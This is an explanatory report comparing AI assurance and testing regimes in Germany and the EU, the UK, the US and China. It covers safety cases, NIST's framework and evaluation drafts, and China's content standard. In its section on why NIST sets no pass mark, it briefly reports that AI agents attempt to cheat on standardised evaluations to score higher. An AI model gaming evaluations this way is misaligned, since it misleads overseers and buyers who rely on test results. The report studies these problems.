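Suppose the factory has a rule that an engineer reviews the detector's miss rate every Monday and stops the line if it is above 1%. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might read the rule, interview the engineer and look at one completed review. For a Type 2 report covering six months, the auditor might pick ten Mondays and ask for the records of those reviews. If two reviews are missing because the engineer was on holiday, and in another week the line kept running with a miss rate of 1.4%, the control existed but did not work reliably.

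A Type 2 report is much more informative, because following a rule for six months is harder than writing one. But it still provides only process assurance. The engineer might have reviewed the figure every Monday while the weekly test bags contained only large pieces of metal that were easy to detect. A Type 2 report also needs a period of operation to examine, so a buyer cannot use one to judge how well the controls around a new system will work.

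### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. A conformity assessment is a formal check that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Under the Act, these include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a quality management system at the provider.

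The kind of system determines who checks it. Providers can assess their own systems for most of the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by features such as their faces, need assessment by an outside body unless the provider has applied recognised European standards, many of which are still in preparation. AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing approval procedure with the AI requirements added.

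Neither a Fraunhofer assessment nor an A5 report replaces this check, but both can supply material for it. Mock and colleagues regard test procedures designed for AI as a precondition for conformity assessment. The provider of a recruitment system could use the Fraunhofer steps to justify its accuracy criteria, and an A5 audit to show that it carries out the risk management it has documented. After launch, a Type 2 audit could help show that the provider monitors the system, which the Act also requires.

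The EU gave providers more time to comply by amending the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply. The European Commission now says the rules will apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

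The EU has moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. According to a commentary on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machines are now on a separate track, on which the Commission has to write the AI requirements into the machinery rules. This track would cover a learned system that stops a conveyor belt when somebody reaches into it. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, still lists machinery among the products with the 2028 date.

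### The German authorities

Germany passed its law implementing the EU AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in July 2026, and it came into force on 29 July. The main supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), it supervises AI used in education, critical infrastructure and the management of workers, among other areas. It also receives complaints about breaches of the Act from anyone in the country.

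Other authorities keep the fields they know:

| System | Who supervises it in Germany |
|---|---|
| Most AI systems, including recruitment | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI directly connected with regulated financial activity | Usually BaFin, the financial regulator |
| AI in products such as medical devices | The existing authority for that product |
| High-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
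| AI that state and local public bodies use | Authorities under the law of each federal state |

The chamber takes no instructions from outside and reports to parliament every year. Its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, so it is more independent of ministers than of the agency's own leadership.

BSI has a smaller formal role than its audit catalogues might suggest. Until Germany names an authority under a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of products, BSI authorises the outside bodies that assess biometric systems. It also works with the Bundesnetzagentur on common requirements for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk AI. In its statement to parliament on the bill, *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), BSI called its cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur the core of the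 project. BaFin writes its own test requirements for the financial firms it supervises, in agreement with BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur.

The German law lets supervisors carry out some inspections remotely, through a system's programming interface, and bring in outside technical help. It sets fines of up to €50,000 for certain failures, such as withholding information from an authority or not giving a person the explanation the Act entitles them to. The Act itself sets much larger fines for breaching its main duties. Public bodies in Germany pay no fines, so a supervisor who finds a fault in a job centre's system has to rely on orders and on the ministry above the job centre.

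How much supervisors will use these powers depends on their staff and expertise. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband welcomed concentrating supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for an effective supervisory system soon. The association represents companies that sell testing and certification, so it has an interest in strict enforcement, but its request is reasonable.

### Judgement in place of a threshold

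A developer who fails a Fraunhofer assessment could fairly complain that a different assessor might have passed them. One assessor might reject the detector for sweetcorn, while another might accept it because it found 99% of the fragments overall. Developers usually know the application better than the assessor does, and may persuade the assessor to use criteria they already know they can meet. A fixed threshold would be harder to negotiate and would treat competing companies alike.

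Poretschkin and colleagues say that the right criteria depend heavily on the application. For example, a system that analyses job applications needs quite different evidence of trustworthiness from one that inspects car bodies. Mock and colleagues make the same point about how strict the requirements should be. A system that recognises people for a self-driving car has to be more reliable than one that recommends purchases in an online shop, so a single reliability threshold would be too low for the car or unnecessarily high for the shop.

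That is a good argument against one threshold for all AI, but a weaker one against a threshold for a particular use. A food authority could set a maximum miss rate for glass in frozen vegetables, much as the EU sets maximum levels for lead in food. The assessor would still be needed, because an overall limit of 1% would not have exposed the problem with sweetcorn. But the limit would stop the factory and its assessor from settling on 5%.

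Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. Providers must state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so buyers will be able to compare two recruitment systems if both providers measured accuracy in the same way.

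## Why does the UK ask for an argument and an assurance profession?

For decades, dangerous industries in the UK have had to make a written argument, called a safety case, that their equipment is safe, because regulators could not write detailed rules fast enough. Before 1974 most industries had their own safety rules, which officials added to after accidents, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. That year's Health and Safety at Work Act set general goals and left organisations to work out how to meet them. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that introduced safety cases to the offshore industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) notes that new defence, nuclear and rail systems also need a safety case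 before approval.

In a German audit, the assessor makes the final decision on which criteria an application must meet. A safety case requires more from the organisation that creates the risk, which must explain why its evidence supports its claims. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work the military manual draws on, called evidence without argument "unexplained" and argument without evidence "unfounded". The vegetable factory's test results would be unexplained in this sense if nobody had written down why results from 600 fragments should hold for next month's peas.

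### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers at York adapted safety cases to machine learning with a method called AMLAS. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) advise teams to follow the method while they develop a learned component, and to return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem. Each stage ends with a piece of written argument, and together these pieces form the component's safety case.

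| Stage | What the team must produce, besides its part of the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on what could go wrong in the whole system |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable versions of those requirements, and a check that they mean the same thing |
| 3. Data | Data requirements with reasons, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checking them |
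| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers did not use, and reasons for choosing that data |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and tests of the component in its final system |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

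*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs in its camera images. In the scoping stage, the team asks how many missed signs would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. It then turns the answer into requirements for the detector, which processes many video frames of each sign. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

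These requirements make sense only for a particular car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the car must brake only after the detector reports a sign in several frames. The requirements also need careful wording, because if testers pooled the frames from all signs, a detector that never detected one sign in twenty could still reach 95%.

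In the requirements stage, the team turns all this into something it can measure during training. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed signs, false detections and how accurately the detector places each sign. The score must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The team must also show that a detector with this score meets the three original requirements. This is hard, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics among the open questions.

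The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not occur on UK roads. It also adds artificial images because too few of the real ones show heavy rain. For completeness, Paterson and colleagues ask for every viable combination of the listed conditions, which could be up to 1,728 combinations. AIST's pairwise coverage would need only about twenty.

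The team divides the data into sets for development, internal testing and verification. During the learning stage it usually trains many models, and several may meet the requirements. It might have to choose between one that misses fewer signs and one that reports fewer signs that aren't there, and it records the reason for its choice.

Verification has to be independent of development. The verification data should contain an unusually high share of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, to show where the model fails. In the last stage, the team repeats tests on the car's own computer, which may need a compressed and less accurate version of the model.

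The argument also has to hold up in real use. When a system for diagnosing prostate cancer entered clinical use with a York-style safety case, staff found a hazard that the original analysis had left out. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then went back to its hazard analysis, at the start of the process.

AMLAS treats the acceptable level of risk as an input that experts or regulators supply. UK safety practice often expects risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", but someone still has to decide what that means for recognising stop signs.

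### One argument and a doubt

A very small part of the stop-sign argument might read as follows:

- **Top claim:** The detector meets its safety requirements for stop signs on the roads where the car will drive.
- **Sub-claim:** It also meets them in fog.
- **Evidence:** In tests with simulated fog, the score stays at 0.90 or higher up to a fog level of 0.5, and the car should not normally meet thicker fog than that.
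- **Doubt:** Real fog may affect the camera differently from simulated fog.

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. If it is correct, the test results no longer support the sub-claim. The top claim then fails too, because the car will drive in fog. The team could photograph stop signs in real fog and repeat the test, or keep the car off the road in fog and narrow the top claim to match. Without the written argument, a reader would see only a test report with a good score.

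Full safety cases contain hundreds of such steps, and engineers often draw them as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. AMLAS supplies template diagrams with blanks for each system's details.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. York later published guidance called SACE for autonomous systems as a whole, including the environment they work in. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages, and the AMLAS safety case feeds into it. SACE can therefore address questions AMLAS leaves out, such as whether the car has another way to notice a junction.

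AMLAS is harder to extend to other kinds of AI, since it assumes that people can supply correct answers for training. Other researchers have applied it to a system that learned by trial and error to recommend doses for patients with sepsis. They found it hard to define unsafe treatment, and doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out a definition together. Paterson and colleagues say their work is mainly about traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

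### What went wrong with the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led an inquiry, and the government published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the accident, but it was wrong about the part of the aircraft where the fire started. As the Military Aviation Authority recounts, the safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system that the aircraft did not have there. It described the hot pipe as in use only when the engines started, although crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had had about 30 such leaks a year in the late 1980s.

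These mistakes happened largely because everyone involved already believed the Nimrod was safe. It had flown for some 30 years, so the organisations assumed that it was "safe anyway" and that they were only documenting this. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) described the same habit in military safety cases generally. Safety case writers argued that equipment was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe.

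The main criticism of safety cases, which also applies to AMLAS, is that a team that starts with the claim that its detector is safe will naturally look for evidence to support it. Ready-made diagrams may make this worse, because filling in the blanks can feel like proving the claim. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. The Military Aviation Authority refuses to provide a template because people might fill it in without much thought.

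### Challenge and explicit doubts

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" and did not want to abolish them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. Almost nobody at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed. Anyone there who worked with the hot pipe could have corrected the claim about when the pipe was in use.

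Supporters of safety cases also rely on independent challenge. Kelly argued that the method needs people skilled at criticising arguments as well as people skilled at building them. An extract from *The Nimrod Review* on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website shows that the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but the safety case still failed. According to Haddon-Cave, it was handed over and signed off during a PowerPoint presentation, with 40% of the risks not properly dealt with. An independent reviewer therefore also needs enough knowledge and time to find the faults, and the authority to delay approval.

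Writing doubts into the argument helps reviewers do this. If the Nimrod safety case had been required to list what would defeat its claim that a fire was unlikely, "fuel leaks more often than we assume" would have been an obvious entry, and the maintenance records would have confirmed it. Authors who are sure of their conclusion may list only doubts they can easily answer, so reviewers should add their own.

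These measures plausibly reduce the bias, but there is little research on how well safety cases work in any form. Habli and colleagues, who are at York themselves, say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main review of the subject relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues take the risk of confirmation bias seriously and note that some engineers would rather spend the money on strict, detailed standards for each field. They add that most other safety methods also lack good evidence.

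### Why the government started with people

Independent challenge depends on competent challengers, and buyers of AI assurance in the UK cannot easily tell who is competent. DSIT, the government's technology department, addressed this problem in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published on 3 September. The roadmap covers outside companies that check other organisations' AI. Their work is much wider than safety cases and includes bias audits and checks on how a company manages AI. DSIT's stated aims are also more commercial than Haddon-Cave's, as it wants more businesses to adopt AI and expects trusted assurance to encourage them.

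DSIT compared three ways to improve the quality of assurance:

| Option | What a buyer would learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | The person doing the work has suitable skills | Few relevant courses and qualifications exist |
| Certify assurance processes | The provider uses a recognised method, for example for bias audits | Certification is slow and expensive, and good practice is still changing |
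| Accredit assurance firms | The firm is competent and impartial at a defined task | There are few standards to accredit firms against, and their services vary widely |

DSIT started with people mainly because it thinks the market is not ready for the alternatives. Assurance firms often combine several methods to suit a client, so a certificate for one method might cover only part of a job. A certificate could also give the false impression that experts agree on the right method. DSIT cites cybersecurity, where certification under one well-known scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms decided it cost too much. A trained auditor can switch to a better test without waiting for a new certificate.

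Even so, DSIT considers it too early to set up a regulated profession like law or dentistry. It wants a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills before any certification or registration scheme. Auditing could come first because it is one of the more mature parts of the field. Research for DSIT with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to understand AI's effects on society as well as the technology, and that firms mostly train them in-house.

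The weakness of this choice is that a qualification applies to a person, not to a particular piece of work, so a well-qualified auditor could still accept simulated fog without asking about it. Clients also usually pay for their own assessments. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases tended to give customers the answer they wanted, and a voluntary code offers limited protection against the pressure to do so. The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products.

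DSIT estimates that the UK's AI assurance market added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people. It says this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so the number is better read as an ambition than as a forecast. The number of companies is also uncertain, since DSIT counts more than 524 operating in the market but elsewhere in the roadmap estimates 161 UK-based assurance firms.

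### The consortium and UKAS

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which is meant to build the profession. DSIT convened it, and BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. The technology trade association techUK runs its industry advisory group. In its first year, the consortium has to write the code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance jobs need, and work out what information assessors need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK's *One year on* reports that all three tasks were still under way a year after the roadmap.

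Better-trained assessors will also need better tests. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement as part of an £11 million government fund for new assurance methods. In September 2026, it asked for evidence to help it decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

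Accreditation is going ahead in one narrow area, although DSIT prefers to start with people. UKAS, the national accreditation body, checks the organisations that issue certificates, and has been developing accreditation for those that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completing the process and twelve more were applying. UKAS was observing their assessments in the UK, the US, China and India.

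UKAS accreditation would give the buyer of a vegetable detector more reason to trust the maker's management certificate. The buyer would still have to ask for the detector's miss rate.

An assessor needs to see much more than a certificate to judge a safety case. DSIT found that assurance firms often struggle to get information because clients worry about trade secrets and security, or don't know what to share. Some assessors get full access to a model, while others see only documents. In the stop-sign example, an assessor who received the test scores but not the images might never learn that the fog was simulated. DSIT suggests secure computing environments in which outsiders can examine a system without taking a copy. The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has piloted one with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

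## Why does the US framework set no pass mark?

Under the US framework, the organisation that builds or uses a system can do everything itself, including deciding how much risk is acceptable, whereas a British safety case depends on outsiders who can challenge it. Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it as a voluntary guide for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST is a measurement and standards agency without a regulator's powers, so it couldn't have enforced a pass mark. It also had other reasons for not setting one, which are easier to see by following a single risk through the framework.

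### One risk, four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose an American company packs frozen vegetables on a line like the one in the earlier examples. Ten contaminated bags a day reach its detector, and the risk is that one ends up in a shop.

Govern covers the whole organisation. Before discussing this particular detector, the company decides who is responsible for AI risks, how much checking different systems need and how to retire a system safely. It might rule that no detector goes on the line until the quality manager, who had no part in building it, has approved it.

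Map means describing the system's setting and what could go wrong there. The engineers write down which vegetables the line packs and who eats them. They also note that a worker at the end of the belt catches about half of what the detector misses. NIST also expects the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance at this stage. The company decides to tolerate at most one contaminated bag reaching the shops every hundred days.

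Under Measure, the team chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records which risks it cannot or will not measure. In tests the detector finds 99% of contaminated bags, so again about one contaminated bag reaches the shops every twenty days, five times the rate the company allows. NIST wants independent assessors, or at least colleagues from outside the development team, to take part in the assessments, which gives some protection against developers testing only on easy bags.

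Manage means deciding whether to go ahead and what to do about the risk. NIST lists four options:

- **Mitigate:** the company could improve the detector until it finds 99.8% of contaminated bags, which would just meet the limit.
- **Transfer:** it could insure itself against a recall, although this protects the company and not the person who bites on the glass.
- **Avoid:** it could decide not to use the detector.
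- **Accept:** it could live with the risk and record that it has done so.

Whichever option the organization chooses, NIST expects it to document the remaining risk for buyers and users and to keep a way to switch the detector off.

A competitor with the same detector and test results but a limit of one bag in twenty days could start production at once, and both companies would have followed the framework.

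### Who sets the limit

The framework therefore does contain a kind of pass mark, because under the measure function NIST expects a team to show that a system's residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation should follow any limit already set by a law, regulator, industry or profession, and otherwise define a reasonable one itself. Like Fraunhofer, NIST reasons that the right limit depends heavily on the use, and it adds that acceptable risk is likely to change over time.

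NIST comes closest to setting a limit of its own in the worst cases, such as when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. NIST says organisations should then safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk. Each organisation still has to judge whether its own system has reached that point.

Regulators can add detail for the industries they supervise, as in banking. OCC (2026), a supervisory framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gives examiners a way to evaluate banks' use of AI, including an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. A bank that puts its lending model in too low a tier may have to defend that choice to an examiner. In industries without such a supervisor, it is mostly left to companies to review their own choices.

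That company could also relax its limit after seeing a disappointing test result. NIST places risk tolerance under its Map function, which normally comes before measurement, so the change should be visible in the company's records, but only to people with access to them.

### The generative AI profile and the revision

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, called a profile, that applies the framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with them. One risk is confabulation, in which a system confidently states something false. For the assistant that answers questions about cleaning procedures, a relevant action is to check the sources it cites, before launch and during use.

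The profile also advises organisations to set minimum performance thresholds and use them when deciding whether to launch a system. NIST evidently accepts thresholds but wants the people responsible for a system to choose them.

The framework is due to change. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These instructions concern the subjects the framework mentions, so they give no reason to expect a pass mark in the new version. NIST has not yet published the revised framework, and still listed it as future work in slides for its advisory committee in March 2026 (NIST, 2026). NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

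### Agreeing on what a test is

A limit of one missed bag in a hundred days is of little use if nobody can measure the miss rate properly. Much of NIST's recent work is therefore on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the US term for checking AI systems. In July 2025 NIST published an outline for an international standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*.

The outline starts by defining its terms because people in AI use them inconsistently. NIST uses "evaluation" as the broadest term, for any documented judgement of how far something meets defined criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, as in ordinary engineering. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified procedure others can repeat. For example, counting how many of 600 fragments the detector finds is a test, while interviewing the workers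 about its false alarms is not, though it can be part of an evaluation.

NIST does not intend to prescribe particular methods in the standard because it thinks the field is developing too quickly. It also acknowledges that some goals are too vague to turn into testable criteria, and that TEVV may never fully settle heavily debated ethical questions. Results go out of date as a system or its surroundings change. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, is generally not achievable for large models, so a chatbot cannot realistically be expected to meet AIST's strictest stability requirement, which calls for a formal guarantee.

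Many findings will be probabilities, so NIST wants evaluators to report what they could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they chose their methods. If the German assessor did this, readers of its report on the vegetable detector would learn that the test contained only 75 fragments in sweetcorn. NIST also warns against measuring the wrong object. A company that examines the security of its model but ignores the servers around it has not shown that the system is secure.

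### NIST proposes and others decide

NIST calls the document a "zero draft" because it comes before the formal drafting of a standard. According to NIST's page on the project, people who work on AI standards had repeatedly told the agency that they needed standards quickly and that a wider range of experts should help write them. Consulting more people usually takes longer, so NIST does much of the consultation and writing before a standards body starts work.

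NIST chooses a topic with advice from the public and publishes an outline. It then writes a full draft, revises it in response to comments and submits it to a standards body. The TEVV draft will go to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the US in SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards. SC 42 produced ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard.

INCITS/AI may decline to put the draft forward, and SC 42 may decline to take it up. If SC 42 accepts it, experts from other countries, including Japan, Germany, the UK and China, can rewrite it. At that stage, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor. The final standard could therefore be stricter or looser than NIST's proposal.

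It is too early to say whether the process is faster. At the end of July 2026, a year after the outline, NIST had not published a full TEVV draft. A second zero draft, on documenting models and datasets for the public, was further along and open for comments until 16 September.

The NIST AI Consortium is one source of advice, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz's slides from the NIST group that runs the project. More than 290 organisations had joined by March 2026, and NIST reorganised the consortium that May. The White House wants NIST to use it to identify proven measurement techniques that work at scale.

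### TEVV-Athlon

NIST offers organisations more practical help in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft it released on 7 August 2026. A system goes through several events, as in a decathlon. Evaluators use tools to collect data from these events, and the data fall into "blocks", each relating to something the organisation wants to measure.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), a commentary by a risk consultant, names the four stages. The table applies them to the cleaning assistant, with invented numbers.

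| Stage | What the factory does |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | It decides what it needs to know, which is whether cleaners who ask the assistant will use the right disinfectant on each machine. |
| Define and construct | It plans two events, a set of 200 questions from the manual and a trial shift with real cleaners. The tools are an answer key and an observer's checklist. |
| Apply and measure | It runs both events. The assistant answers 194 of the 200 questions correctly, but names the wrong disinfectant in 6 of 40 conversations during the trial. |
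| Synthesise and interrogate | It works out why the results differ and what they justify. |

The assistant scored 97% on the manual questions because the testers had copied the manual's wording. A cleaner is more likely to ask what to put on "the big slicer", which is ambiguous because the factory has three slicers. The error rate was 15% in 40 real conversations, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere between about 6% and 30%. If the factory had relied only on a 95% pass mark for the manual questions, it would have approved the assistant. Instead, it might make cleaners pick the machine from a menu, then repeat the trial.

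According to Marks, NIST makes a related point in the draft using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. Developers who know their assistant must answer those 200 questions will work on those questions. NIST recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, and testing both in real conditions and on benchmarks.

When the comment period closed on 6 October 2026, the method was still in its first public draft and NIST had not given a date for a final version. On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on another guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using AI. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered in September to replace "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

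### What commenters asked for

Large technology companies favor NIST's approach. In 2025 IBM urged the White House to keep using the framework to bring allies' AI policies closer to America's, according to a keynote by Schlenoff of NIST. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology executives, praised the TEVV outline for not mandating methods.

In the same letter, however, TechNet asked for much more standardisation. It wanted a library of mathematically defined metrics for different risks, so that buyers could compare different companies' products. It also wanted a common scale for the severity of faults, modelled on the one security experts use for software vulnerabilities. TechNet complained that the outline covered attacks by testers only in an appendix, and asked NIST to make them a core part of checking high-risk systems. It also called for a section on AI agents, which take actions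 on their own, and for monitoring after launch.

TechNet in effect proposes common measurements without common limits. Common measurements would be an improvement, since two companies' miss rates are comparable only if both counted misses in the same way. But TechNet wants companies to choose metrics from the library according to their own circumstances, so a company could choose the ones that make its product look best.

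Marks has the opposite worry. In his experience, organisations become good at showing that they completed a security assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He values TEVV-Athlon's flexibility but expects auditors and executives to press for a checklist. Before relying on a result, he would ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, what limited the results and what they left untested.

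*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools and safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for evaluating advanced AI, and now runs an AI company. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has been planning since July to grade models itself in selected areas, using exclusive data. Developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether the questions are any good.

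### Can anyone fail?

A company cannot fail the framework the way a car fails an inspection, because nobody has set a limit that applies to every company. It can still fall short by skipping steps or exceeding its own limit. If a supermarket hears that both its vegetable suppliers "follow the NIST framework", it still cannot tell whose peas contain more glass. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues more generally that common tools and metrics are essential for reliable and consistent assessments.

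NIST's best defence for setting no pass mark is that methods for measuring AI aren't ready. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST has also found that AI agents attempt to cheat on standardised evaluations to score higher, and that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A compulsory minimum score on such a benchmark would have given companies a reason to improve the score and buyers a false sense of security. The benchmark would also be hard to replace once companies had written the score into contracts. In an earlier draft plan for measuring AI, NIST doubted that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for so many applications.

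This defence is convincing for chatbots and agents, but much less so for the vegetable detector. In the TEVV outline, NIST itself describes supervised learning as relatively mature, with well-established evaluation methods. The framework would allow a food regulator to set a maximum miss rate for glass, like the one suggested earlier for Germany.

For uses without such a limit, companies could at least publish the risk tolerance they chose and how they measured their systems against it. NIST asks them to document both but does not require them to show either to anyone outside the company. If the suppliers published this information, the supermarket would see that one allows a contaminated bag every hundred days and the other allows one every twenty.

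## What must a generative AI service in China show before it opens to the public?

When assessors question a generative AI model about 31 risks listed in a Chinese national standard, at least 90% of its answers must contain none of them. NIST leaves this kind of pass mark to each company. The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an annotated English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

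The standard covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It does not cover the vegetable detector, which generates no content, or the factory's cleaning assistant, which only employees use. A recipe assistant on the same company's website would be covered.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, based the standard on a technical document it published in February 2024. Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the final version, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies therefore had a say in the limits they now have to meet, which probably helped keep them achievable.

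The Chinese title contains the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. The drafters used "security" in their own English title, but CSET mostly translates the word as "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. The requirements cover both safety and security. A provider has to keep its chatbot from producing discriminatory answers. It also has to separate the environment where it trains the model from the one that serves users, so that data does not leak between them.

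### The 31 risks

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, using a person's likeness without permission |
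| Failures in services with higher safety requirements | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance |

Political content comes first in the list. The first entry is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and the third is separatism. The same group includes material that companies in many countries try to filter out, such as the promotion of violence, but the order reflects official priorities. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, calls control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have played a supplementary role.

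The percentage depends on which answers the assessors count as failures. They might have to judge, for example, whether a blunt answer about air pollution harms the national image. Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, such as "other commercial violations". TC260 expects written procedures and criteria for recognising each risk, which should help one team of assessors to judge consistently. It does not supply the criteria, so another team could reach a different percentage from the same answers.

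### Checking the training data

Before a provider collects data from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" (mainly content in the first four groups of risks), the provider may not collect from that source. After collecting the data, the provider must check another sample against the same limit before using the data for training.

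Suppose the company behind the recipe assistant wants to use a cooking forum, and 30 of the 1,000 posts it samples insult people from a particular region. That is 3%, so it may collect the forum's posts. If a second sample then contains 60 such posts, the company has to give up the whole forum, including the harmless recipes.

Providers also have to filter all the data they keep. Appendix B of the standard, which describes how to assess a service, requires people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software must also check at least 10% of all the data of each type, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

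The higher pass mark for software is reasonable, since software tends to overlook problems that a human reader would notice. But the checking software uses keywords and classification models, and the provider may have filtered its data the same way. If it used the same classifier for both, the check would miss whatever the filter missed. The human readers are the main protection against this. Even a collection that scores 96% can contain a lot of bad material, because 4% of a billion texts is 40 million.

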